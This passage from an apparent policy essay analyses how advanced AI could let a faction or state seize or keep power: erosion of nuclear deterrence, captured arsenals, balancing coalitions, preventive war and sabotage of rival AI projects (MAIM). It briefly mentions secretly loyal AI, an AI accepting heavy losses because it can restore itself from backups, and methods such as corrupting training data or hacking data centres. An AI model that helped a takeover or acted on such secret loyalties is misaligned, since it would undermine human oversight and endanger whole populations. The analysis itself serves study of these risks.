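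Pimpale estimates that even the full 100,000 interceptors would stop only about ten missiles fired from one place, because most interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. An American Ohio-class submarine carries 20 missiles. Pimpale would add improved ground-based interceptors, and lasers might also help, but the attacker would need all of these systems to work the first time anyone used them together.

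The defender may be slow as well. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. A rival that needed two to five years could be ready long before a defender had a new class of submarine. Decoys and tunnels take much less time, though, and Pimpale agrees that defenders could build them fairly quickly. But Pimpale argues that the side with better AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than the other side could think of new ones.

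Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the outcome depends on whether the attacker's technology improves faster than the defender can adapt. They think the defender will usually adapt fast enough, because it only has to create doubt, while the attacker needs near certainty. Large constellations of satellites and sensors would also be visible, giving the defender time to respond. They worry more about AI that gets more out of intelligence the United States already collects, because other countries might not know that this capability had improved. Very fast AI progress could then open what they call a window of vulnerability.

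Retaliatory forces have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. *Just Like Yesterday New Critiques of the Nuclear Revolution* (2023), a review of recent books, describes Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's argument that a nuclear stalemate is hard to reach and hard to keep. But the United States never used these advantages to attack, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union in the four years after 1945 when it alone had the bomb. Winter-Levy thinks a president would hesitate to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's assessment that it had found every target. A faction with fewer scruples and fewer people to persuade might be more willing to do so.

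*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. It argues that Russia, which has a huge arsenal but hardly any AI industry, might hold out for years while its economy and other weapons became obsolete, and that smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm. It concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which is useful only if the country can develop or obtain advanced AI before the time runs out.

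Horowitz is more cautious, expecting that tracking trucks and submarines will stay difficult for reasons unrelated to AI, such as limits on batteries and underwater communications, but that the risk would grow if all of these technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, which may be too late. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Progress on factories, rockets and submarines hasn't sped up nearly as much.

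The two sides disagree more about how quickly AI can turn designs into working equipment than about physics. The specialists on submarines and missile defence mostly have the better evidence about what happens if progress is gradual. Glaser, introducing a set of studies on these technologies, concludes that American prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation are poor and declining. I don't think we can learn much from those studies about a world in which one country does decades of military research in two years.

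### What frightened states might do

Goldstein and Salib argue that the most important question in the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is how it will affect nuclear deterrence. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but without it everyone is in danger whoever wins, because countries that fear losing their deterrent will take risks to keep it. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether deterrence will survive. They note that nuclear weapons are old, simple machines, mostly isolated from computer networks, and they think people in this debate too readily imagine AI that can do anything. But they also think the most common mistake is to underestimate AI.

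A country that feared the assassination of its leaders could authorise more officers to launch nuclear weapons, or build a dead-hand system that fires unless someone regularly sends a code to stop it. A desperate state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping that the prospect of nuclear winter would deter other countries. Missile defences could not stop such a detonation. All of these measures would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

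*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that faster warfare could push governments to hand some nuclear decisions to AI, even though several have said they won't. Governments may also have a strategic reason to do so. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people find nuclear threats more credible when an automated system backs them, because nobody can lose their nerve at the last moment. A "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically, could therefore deter an attacker who had hoped to frighten or manipulate the defender's leaders, but it could also start a war by mistake.

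### Attacks that drew no nuclear reply

Nuclear weapons have recently failed to deter serious attacks. In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026), Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, discusses Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025. Russia had said that an attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but it responded with conventional weapons. In March 2026 Iran targeted Israel's plutonium-producing reactor at Dimona, and Israel made no nuclear threat. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, struck deep inside each other's territory in May 2025.

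Gottemoeller concludes that the threat of nuclear retaliation is weakening and that countries should invest more in denial, such as defences around their nuclear bases. Galileo, in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, worries that accurate non-nuclear weapons are also making nuclear forces easier to destroy. If so, an attacker might be able to disarm a nuclear state without using nuclear weapons.

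These cases don't show that a nuclear state would let someone conquer it. Russia kept nearly all its nuclear forces after the attack on the bombers, and nobody was about to overrun Moscow or Jerusalem. NATO has stayed out of direct combat with Russia throughout the war in Ukraine, and Russia has mostly avoided hitting NATO territory. D'Ambruoso, writing for the think tank Defense Priorities in 2023, took this mutual caution as evidence that new technology had not changed how nuclear states treat each other. Gottemoeller herself says Russia seems to have come close to using a nuclear weapon in 2022, when its troops were retreating and no one was threatening Russia's existence.

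A faction might learn from these cases to take what it wants in small steps. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States builds overwhelming conventional strength around Taiwan, uses propaganda to persuade Chinese leaders that war is hopeless, and sabotages rivals in ways it could deny. Each step would be too small to justify a nuclear war. But according to the essay, nobody can predict which demand will provoke a nuclear response, because that depends on a leader's pride and domestic troubles as well as the demand itself. If each step carried a 2% risk of a nuclear response, the risk over thirty steps would be about 45%.

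### When the threat would restrain a faction

Nuclear retaliation requires a known attacker. A missile can be traced, but a faction could attack through hacked systems, secretly loyal AI or unmarked drones. Pimpale mentions false-flag attacks, which make someone else look responsible, as a way to delay retaliation during a first strike. A government may then retaliate against the wrong country, or fail to identify the attacker in time to respond.

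Deterrence also requires the attacker to value something that the missiles can destroy. An elected president normally cares about the country's cities, if only because voters live there, but a faction might care mainly about its own survival and its data centres. A commenter on the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI system could accept the loss of 99% of its side, because the surviving 1% could restore everything from backups. The author agreed that an attacker with less to lose needs a smaller military advantage before attacking, and added that rulers will have less reason to protect civilians once machines do the work.

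The formula for a first strike gives the same result. If an attacker minds retaliation a tenth as much as a normal government would, *D* falls from 100 to 10. With a 60% chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 7 instead of 67. A defender can partly offset this by targeting what the faction does value, including its factories, power stations and leaders' bunkers, but it would have to know where they are.

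Finally, a nuclear threat is believable only if the provocation is serious enough. If a faction used drones to seize the White House, Britain and France would not threaten to bomb the United States, because they would be threatening the people they wanted to help and the faction would know they were bluffing. The same is true if a faction starts arresting its opponents. Foreign nuclear weapons are therefore almost useless against the seizure and consolidation of power.

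Nuclear weapons are much more useful against expansion, at least when the target has its own. If a faction's drones were about to overrun France, the French government would have little left to lose, and the faction could see that. It is less clear that a nuclear state would retaliate if the faction blockaded it or attacked its ally. Amodei's doubt about whether a democracy would answer a drone swarm with nuclear weapons applies most strongly to an attack that kills few people and leaves the government in place but helpless. A nuclear state could reduce that doubt by saying in advance that it would treat the destruction of its army by drones as grounds for using nuclear weapons. It would then have to be willing to follow through, or risk the embarrassment Russia suffered over its bombers.

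### Capturing an arsenal

Wiblin's point that a captured arsenal would keep foreign rescuers out follows from Winter-Levy's balance of nerves. If a foreign coalition tried to remove a faction from Washington, Moscow or Beijing, the faction would be fighting for its survival, while most members of the coalition could withdraw. Once it had the arsenal, the faction would have the same protection as North Korea's government, with far more weapons. Park, who studied three of the conflicts of 2025, argues that nuclear-armed states use their arsenals to exploit the opportunities they provide as well as to ward off threats. A faction could likewise use a captured arsenal as cover for conventional attacks on weaker countries.

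The faction might not need full control of the nuclear arsenal to deter other countries from intervening. A government considering it couldn't be sure that the missile crews would disobey the new rulers, and a 5% chance of losing several cities would probably keep it out.

Control of the nuclear arsenal would depend on who carried out the coup. An American president who used autonomous weapons to stay in office would keep sole authority over the arsenal throughout. If a general or company executive removed the president, launch authority would pass to the vice president and then down the line of succession. The usurper could gain control only if the officers who handle launch orders accepted the usurper as the lawful commander. The faction would presumably try to capture the president alive or install a successor who looked legitimate.

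During the Soviet coup of August 1991, it was unclear for about three days who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. Three people had briefcases for authorising a launch: Gorbachev, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Gorbachev's stopped working when the plotters cut off his communications, and the defence minister was one of the plotters. They had no reason to start a nuclear war, and commanders further down the chain might have refused to fight one for them. But any foreign government thinking of intervening would have had to guess whether it would face nuclear retaliation.

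A group with nuclear weapons nearby can't necessarily use them. When French generals rebelled in Algiers in April 1961, France had a nuclear device at a test site in the Algerian desert. French officials detonated it during the revolt, perhaps to keep it from the rebels, although historians disagree about the motive. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, the authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base, where experts believed the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs. American troops guarded the bombs, which had electronic locks that required a code. Such locks would prevent a rebel colonel from using the bombs, but not a head of state who has the codes.

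Submarine crews and missile officers are therefore among the last people who can refuse a faction's orders. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a warning of an American attack as a malfunction, which may have prevented a war. Horowitz expects autocrats to be tempted to automate parts of the nuclear chain of command because they don't trust their soldiers to obey. Britain, France, China and the United States have said that they will keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, but a faction that took over one of these countries could ignore that promise. If the chain of command were automated, the faction would no longer need crews to obey, and foreign governments could no longer hope that crews would refuse to launch.

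A captured arsenal would not help the faction much at home. The faction could not, for example, end a general strike by threatening to destroy its own capital. Loyal officers who still controlled a submarine could not credibly threaten to bomb the faction either, because they would be bombing the country where their families live. They might help most by announcing that they will not obey the faction, which would at least make its threats to other countries less convincing.

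### Countries with no bomb and no reliable ally

Slightly under half of the world's people live in the nine nuclear states. About 700 million more live in the non-nuclear members of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American protection. The remaining people, roughly 3.7 billion or 45% of the total, have governments with neither their own nuclear weapons nor a firm promise of American protection. They produce only about a fifth of the world's output.

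Ukraine belongs to this group. *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* (Chyba, 2025) calls the Russian invasion a failure of deterrence, though perhaps an unavoidable one, and notes that Ukraine remains unconquered. It has survived because it fought and richer countries sent it weapons. A country facing a faction with much better AI might not last long enough for outside help to arrive.

Goldstein and Salib expect a country that wins the AI race to gain most in conflicts over third countries. Nuclear powers don't normally threaten nuclear war over each other's attacks on such countries, so whoever has the better conventional forces can expect to win. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten China with nuclear weapons over the South China Sea. A faction could take over a large part of the world without attacking any nuclear state.

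If the faction captured the United States, the country that had protected America's allies would become a threat to them. Britain and France would still have their own nuclear weapons, but British submarines use missiles from a pool that the United States maintains, and neither country has promised to risk its own cities to defend Japan. Some allies already doubt American protection. Gottemoeller reports that Poland's president and several German politicians have suggested that their countries should get nuclear weapons, and that South Koreans increasingly want them too.

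Gottemoeller thinks that more nuclear states would mean more accidents and more chances for terrorists, and that recent wars show nuclear weapons provide little protection against conventional attack. Someone who worries mainly about a faction conquering the world might accept some of that risk, since the faction would have to find and destroy each new arsenal, but a faction could also capture one. Nuclear weapons would be especially dangerous in countries with weak civilian control over their armies, because a coup there could give a small group permanent protection from everyone outside.

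## Models of rivalry: alliances, preventive attack and the length of a lead

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, but together they could be much stronger than a faction that had captured a single country. Even the United States has only about a quarter of the world's output and 4% of its people. Containing the faction would require enough other states to act together before its lead became too large.

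### Why states unite against the strongest, and why they may not

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state grows much stronger than its neighbours, they will see it as a threat and balance against it by arming, forming alliances, or copying whatever made it strong. In the theory's strongest version, balancing always keeps one state from dominating the others for long. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, quote Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern advocate, who thought balancing had worked "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence comes from Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany.

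Balancing can fail because every state benefits from stopping a conqueror, but only those that fight suffer the losses. A distant state is about as safe staying out of the war as joining it, provided the others win, so it has a reason to leave the fighting to the conqueror's neighbours. If the neighbours expect no help, they may submit on good terms rather than lose a war.

States may also be slow to agree on who the threat is. If a faction took over the United States, India and Japan might still worry more about China, and Poland about Russia. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a state may reasonably side with a strong but distant power against a slightly weaker neighbor, and discover too late that it has helped the more dangerous one.

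A would-be conqueror can also divide its opponents. Suppose it has 40 units of military power and six other states have 10 each. Together the six have 60 and can stop it. If it pays two of them to stay neutral, the other four have only 40, and either side could win a war. If one of those four then joins the conqueror for a share of the spoils, the conqueror's side has 50 against 30. After it wins, the two neutral states have 20 between them and no other state left to help them.

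Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares China between 656 and 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815. Both had many competing states that fought constantly and formed alliances against the strongest. Europe stayed divided, but in China the state of Qin conquered all the others. Hui argues that a conqueror faces hostile alliances and the rising cost of ruling distant territory, but can overcome them by dividing its enemies, deceiving them, and reforming its own government to raise more soldiers and taxes. Qin conquered its last six rivals in nine years. One of them, Qi, stayed out of the war while Qin defeated the other five, then surrendered almost without a fight.

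### The record outside Europe

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests the theory outside modern Europe. Its eight case studies cover more than 2,000 years, including the rise of Assyria and Rome, the Greek cities' dealings with Persia, ancient India and China, the Americas, and East Asia before 1900. Kaufman and colleagues, who edited the book of these studies, write that the outcome was domination "over and over again". A state counted as dominant if it controlled most of the others. Wohlforth and colleagues treat all eight cases as counterexamples to the claim that balancing reliably prevents domination.

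One clear counterexample is enough to refute a universal law, so Wohlforth and colleagues didn't need a representative sample, and their eight cases can't be used to estimate how often balancing fails. Balancing also sometimes succeeded in these cases. For example, Greek cities drove back a Persian invasion in 480–479 BC, although many others had submitted or stayed neutral. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a 2009 blog post by the political scientist Daniel Nexon, suggests that scholars who explain world politics through relative power can hardly do without some weaker version of the theory.

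Wohlforth and colleagues found that domination was most likely when the conqueror could govern what it took, so that each conquest made it stronger, and when no new powers could enter from outside. Europe's balance survived partly because Russia and later the United States joined in from its edges. In a worldwide contest there are no outside powers left to join, and AI could make conquered territory easier to govern by doing much of the administrative work. On these two counts, a faction with advanced AI would be better placed than Napoleon was, but unlike the ancient conquerors, it would have to worry about nuclear weapons.

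More recent history is ambiguous. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no equal, yet no group of major powers formed a military alliance against it. Many probably saw no need to, since the United States wasn't trying to conquer them. China did build up its own forces, which counts as balancing, but this took decades.

A coalition that took decades to form would be far too slow if AI greatly accelerated research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a scenario in which the past century's technological and political changes happen in ten years. On that timeline, the United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. In practice, technology would speed up much more than diplomacy, so a coalition that needs five years to form might face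 weapons that today's researchers would take fifty years to develop.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

Fast shifts in power can also give states a reason to attack early. War is so destructive that there should nearly always be a peaceful settlement both sides would prefer. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders fight anyway. Part of his answer was the commitment problem, in which a rising state can offer its rival a fair deal today, but nothing stops it from demanding a better one once it is stronger.

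Suppose two states must divide something worth 100. If they go to war, the winner takes all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today but expects only a 20% chance next year.

| | Declining state's chance of winning | What war is worth to it | Most the rising state would concede to avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 50 | 70 |
| Next year | 20% | 10 | 30 |

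War today is worth 50 to the declining state (60 minus 10 lost in the fighting) and 30 to the rising one (40 minus 10). Both would therefore prefer a deal that gave the declining state 60 and the rising state 40. But next year the rising state could get 70 by fighting, so it would reject any deal that left its rival more than 30. The declining state expects this and attacks now, because 50 is better than 30. Even if the rising state offered it everything for the coming year, that wouldn't make up for decades as the weaker state.

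In general, the declining state has a reason to attack if the expected shift in power is greater than the two states' combined losses from war. Here the shift is 40 points and the combined losses are 20. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45%, the shift would be 15. The rising state could then leave the declining state as much as 55 next year and do no worse than by fighting, so peace would be possible.

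Nuclear weapons change the result by making war far more destructive. If each side's losses from war were 90, the combined losses would be 180, more than any possible shift in power. The declining state would then do better to accept its decline, provided both sides kept their second-strike capability.

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's theory to a period of very rapid AI progress. States keep many of their promises today because others can punish them for cheating. A state with a large enough lead in AI might be able to stop others from punishing it, so its rivals would have little reason to trust its promises. They might conclude that they had to start a war before its lead grew that large. A technology that threatened to eliminate their nuclear forces could bring them to this conclusion before anyone had finished building it.

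Cotton-Barratt also worries about leaders whose interests differ from their country's. Nuclear war is very unpopular, which normally restrains anyone who needs public support. A dictator who expected to rule through AI, without needing other people, might worry less about its unpopularity.

The essay recommends that states agree early on how to share both the power and the material benefits that come from AI. In the example, the rising state could keep the peace by giving up some of its ability to exploit its future strength. It might let its rival keep enough AI chips to stay competitive. A promise to be generous later would be much less convincing.

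### A faction gathering strength at home

The commitment problem can also arise within a country. Suppose a company is building drone factories, or a president is putting loyalists in charge of an automated army. Either may promise never to use these weapons against the government, but nobody could hold them to it once they controlled enough force. This gives opponents a reason to act while they are still stronger.

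Opponents usually risk and lose much less by acting early against a faction than by fighting a war. A legislature can refuse funding, a board can dismiss an executive, and a court can order an inspection. By Fearon's reasoning, opponents should therefore be willing to use such measures against even a modest shift in power.

Their main difficulty is that they don't know whether a faction exists. Suppose a coup would do society 100 units of harm, and there is a 5% chance that the head of an AI project is planning one. The expected harm is 5 units. Closing the project would be an overreaction if it did 20 units of harm, but an inspection that did 1 unit would be worthwhile if it caught more than a fifth of such plots. This is a good argument for routine inspections, which don't require anyone to accuse the project's leader.

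A faction that understood this would hide its strength. But commanders have no reason to fear the faction if they don't know that most of the army's machines will obey it. So the faction would eventually have to reveal its strength, and it would want to do so too suddenly for anyone to respond.

Discovery could also make a faction attack sooner. Once investigators are close, the plotters expect to grow weaker, and the government can't easily promise them leniency. The Turkish officers who attempted a coup in July 2016 reportedly started several hours early because the intelligence service had received a warning. This probably contributed to their failure, because many people were still awake and went out to resist. A faction with autonomous weapons could more easily attack at short notice, so investigators might do well to disable the weapons or restrict their movement before asking questions.

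### Sabotage between AI powers

Sabotaging an AI project is much less dangerous than starting a nuclear war, so a state that feared falling behind might find sabotage an attractive form of preventive attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

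One argument is that a country racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of the AI, it might dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI might endanger everyone. On this view, the rivals will try to disable the project, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several levels of escalation. A rival would begin by spying on the developers' messages and devices. It could then secretly corrupt the training data, or make the chips fail more often, so that the finished model is disappointing for no obvious reason. If that didn't work, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. Later it would launch missiles at data centres, and then threaten targets unrelated to AI.

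Protecting a project against all of this would be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. An enemy could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still threaten it after it opened. They conclude that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, although governments would have to maintain it. They suggest building data centres away from cities, letting rivals inspect them, and stating in advance how they would respond to particular actions.

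Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM works mostly through deterrence by denial, because sabotage can stop someone from finishing an AI system. It could therefore work even against a reckless leader, though the danger of escalation would be greater. But Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that MAIM requires rational actors.

The history of nuclear programmes shows that states don't always act on fears of a rival's progress, and that when they do, they may gain only time. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and expanded the programme. In an AI race, though, a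 delay of a few months could be valuable if the saboteur used it to catch up.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The claims are that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it would respond with sabotage that delays the project by at least six months, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts these at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which gives about 25% for all three. If each were 80% likely instead, the result would be 51%, so fairly small disagreements about the claims make a large difference to the conclusion.

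Much of the disagreement is about when China would act. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but AI improves gradually, and the United States could expand its data centres in steps too small to justify a Chinese attack. Delaney replies that unclear limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never shot any down. China could also start with minor sabotage to show where its limits are.

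China might prefer to catch up. If it could steal American models or copy their methods quickly enough, it could avoid the dangers of sabotage. But it might not have enough chips to benefit fully from a stolen model. Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so the Chinese government might not recognise the threat until it was too late to respond.

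Inspections could reduce guesswork, but nobody yet knows how to do them well. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system is going to do. Inspectors might be able to count chips and check a data centre's electricity use, but they would learn much less about the purpose of the work inside.

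### Whether sabotage could stop a hidden faction

MAIM is designed to stop one state from dominating others. It could also stop a faction within a state by accident, because sabotage that delays a national AI project also delays anyone secretly planning to take over the project. But to seize Washington, a faction needs only enough control over the machines already stationed there, not superintelligence that could overpower China. China might therefore see nothing alarming enough to justify an attack until after the coup.

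Foreign intelligence agencies might still discover the plot. They would already be looking for details of the project, and they might notice that its systems gave special treatment to one person's orders. But a rival government wouldn't necessarily warn the United States. It might hope to blackmail the plotter, or welcome the chaos that a failed coup would cause. If China did warn the United States, many Americans would suspect that the warning was an attempt to sabotage the project.

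Protection against sabotage could also help a faction, by leaving fewer people able to notice a secret loyalty. A government that feared foreign hackers and spies would have good reason to move its AI project to a remote site, limit access to a few trusted people, and keep its results secret. Delaney writes that people who favour MAIM, by contrast, might not want data centres to have the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see inside. But hackers who can see inside may also be able to alter the AI, perhaps on behalf of a faction.

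The best compromise is probably to let several domestic institutions inspect the project even if foreigners can't. Courts, legislators and a competing AI company would have a much stronger interest than the Chinese government in preventing an American coup, and they could respond without risking a war.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A faction might avoid provoking a coalition if it could become dominant through economic growth rather than conquest. A comparison with the British Empire, which Davidson credits to Carl Shulman, suggests how. Britain's economy grew 8.6-fold relative to the rest of the world's during its rise. If the American economy did the same, it would go from a third of the size of all the others combined to almost three times their size, or about 74% of world output.

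Britain needed four centuries, during which its economy grew only about 0.5% a year faster than the rest of the world's. A faction would presumably want to move faster. The table shows how much faster than everyone else's its economy would have to grow each year if it started with the American share of 25%.

| Final share of world output | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
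| 50% | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| 74% | 54% | 24% | 11% |
| 99% | 212% | 77% | 33% |

China's economy grew about 10% a year for three decades, while the world's grew around 3%. The same advantage, roughly 7 percentage points, would bring the United States to half of world output in less than twenty years. But China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, and no leading economy has grown anywhere near that fast. Reaching most of the other figures in the table would require machines that can build more machines with little human help.

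If the takeover destroyed a fifth of the American economy, the same 8.6-fold increase would still bring the faction's share of the world economy to 70%, instead of 74%. Strikes and sanctions that caused a single deep recession would therefore do much less to contain the faction than measures that kept its growth rate down.

Control also depends on more than output. By 1900 Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people with 8% of world output, because its industrial weapons were far better than those of the people it conquered. But it couldn't have conquered Germany or the United States, which had industrialised too. Britain had tried to keep its technology to itself, banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Foreigners obtained the technology anyway, and the American economy overtook Britain's well before 1900. Whether an AI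 leader could dominate other great powers depends on whether it could prevent similar copying.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers whether the leading country could end up with more than 99% of world output. The argument relies on superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. Suppose a country's output doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, then in six weeks, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. After the leader's first doubling, its economy is 1.4 times as large as its rival's. After the fourth, it is 4.8 times as large, although the rival is still six months behind. If every doubling took twelve months, the ratio would stay at 1.4.

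Growth can't accelerate forever. If both countries ran into the same limits on energy and materials, the rival would catch up six months after the leader reached them. The leader would have to secure a lasting advantage before then, perhaps by claiming resources in space or disarming its rival.

Davidson deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily, which sceptics expect them to do. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the essay, thinks that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a large enough head start, which might be only months, provided that nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong blockade. Economic growth might therefore let a faction avoid conquering its rivals, but it would still need them not to attack or blockade it while it grew.

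A blockade could be effective at first. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. If a faction captured the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop supplying it. Its existing chips would keep working, so the blockade would slow its growth without stopping it immediately. The faction could respond by threatening Taiwan, or divide the coalition by offering cheap medicines and robots to countries that kept trading. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make its own advanced chips in case of a war over Taiwan. That would be prudent in a war with China, but it would also remove one of the better ways to pressure an American dictator.

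The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew faster than the rest, and says the administration is preparing for "American AI dominance". The phrase may mean little more than selling a lot of American technology, but a rival that took it literally would face the commitment problem and might act before the divergence began.

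### How large today's leads are

The leading AI companies are currently close together. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that their systems were fairly similar, but also thought that a single supplier might come to dominate, because developing a system is very expensive while serving one more customer costs very little.

The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones. Limited access to advanced chips could widen this gap, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have said that it constrains them.

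These comparisons cover only models that people outside the companies can use. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and a faction inside one of these companies would have access to its unreleased models. A company could appear level with its competitors while privately being several months ahead.

A lead of a given length also gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the leader's models could do tasks that take people 27 hours, the models of a rival six months behind could do tasks that take people about eight and a half hours. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

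### Whether slightly weaker AI is good enough

A defender may not need AI as good as the attacker's. Delaney thinks China is unlikely to end up powerless if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal may be able to tolerate an even larger gap. For a country or army without one, the tolerable gap depends on the kind of fighting.

In a battle between drones, numbers could make up for quality. Lanchester's square law is a simple model of battles in which every machine on one side can fire at every machine on the other. In this model, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each machine multiplied by the square of the number of machines. If a faction has 10,000 drones that are each twice as effective as the government's, the government can match it with about 14,000. With 20,000, the government has twice the faction's strength. Real battles are more complicated,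 and the model assumes that the government's drones aren't destroyed on the ground in a surprise attack. But it suggests that a modest lead in AI wouldn't let a small force defeat a much larger one that was ready and willing to fight.

A larger force helps much less against hacking. If all 20,000 government drones run the same software, one undiscovered flaw could disable every one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a particular advantage against power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years because they can't easily shut the systems down. Software that is updated often, such as a web browser, is harder to attack. A defender with slightly weaker AI might therefore do reasonably well if it had used that AI to find and repair flaws before the attack and its weapons ran on several kinds of software. A defender that waited until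 the attack began could lose its whole force to an opponent only a few months ahead.
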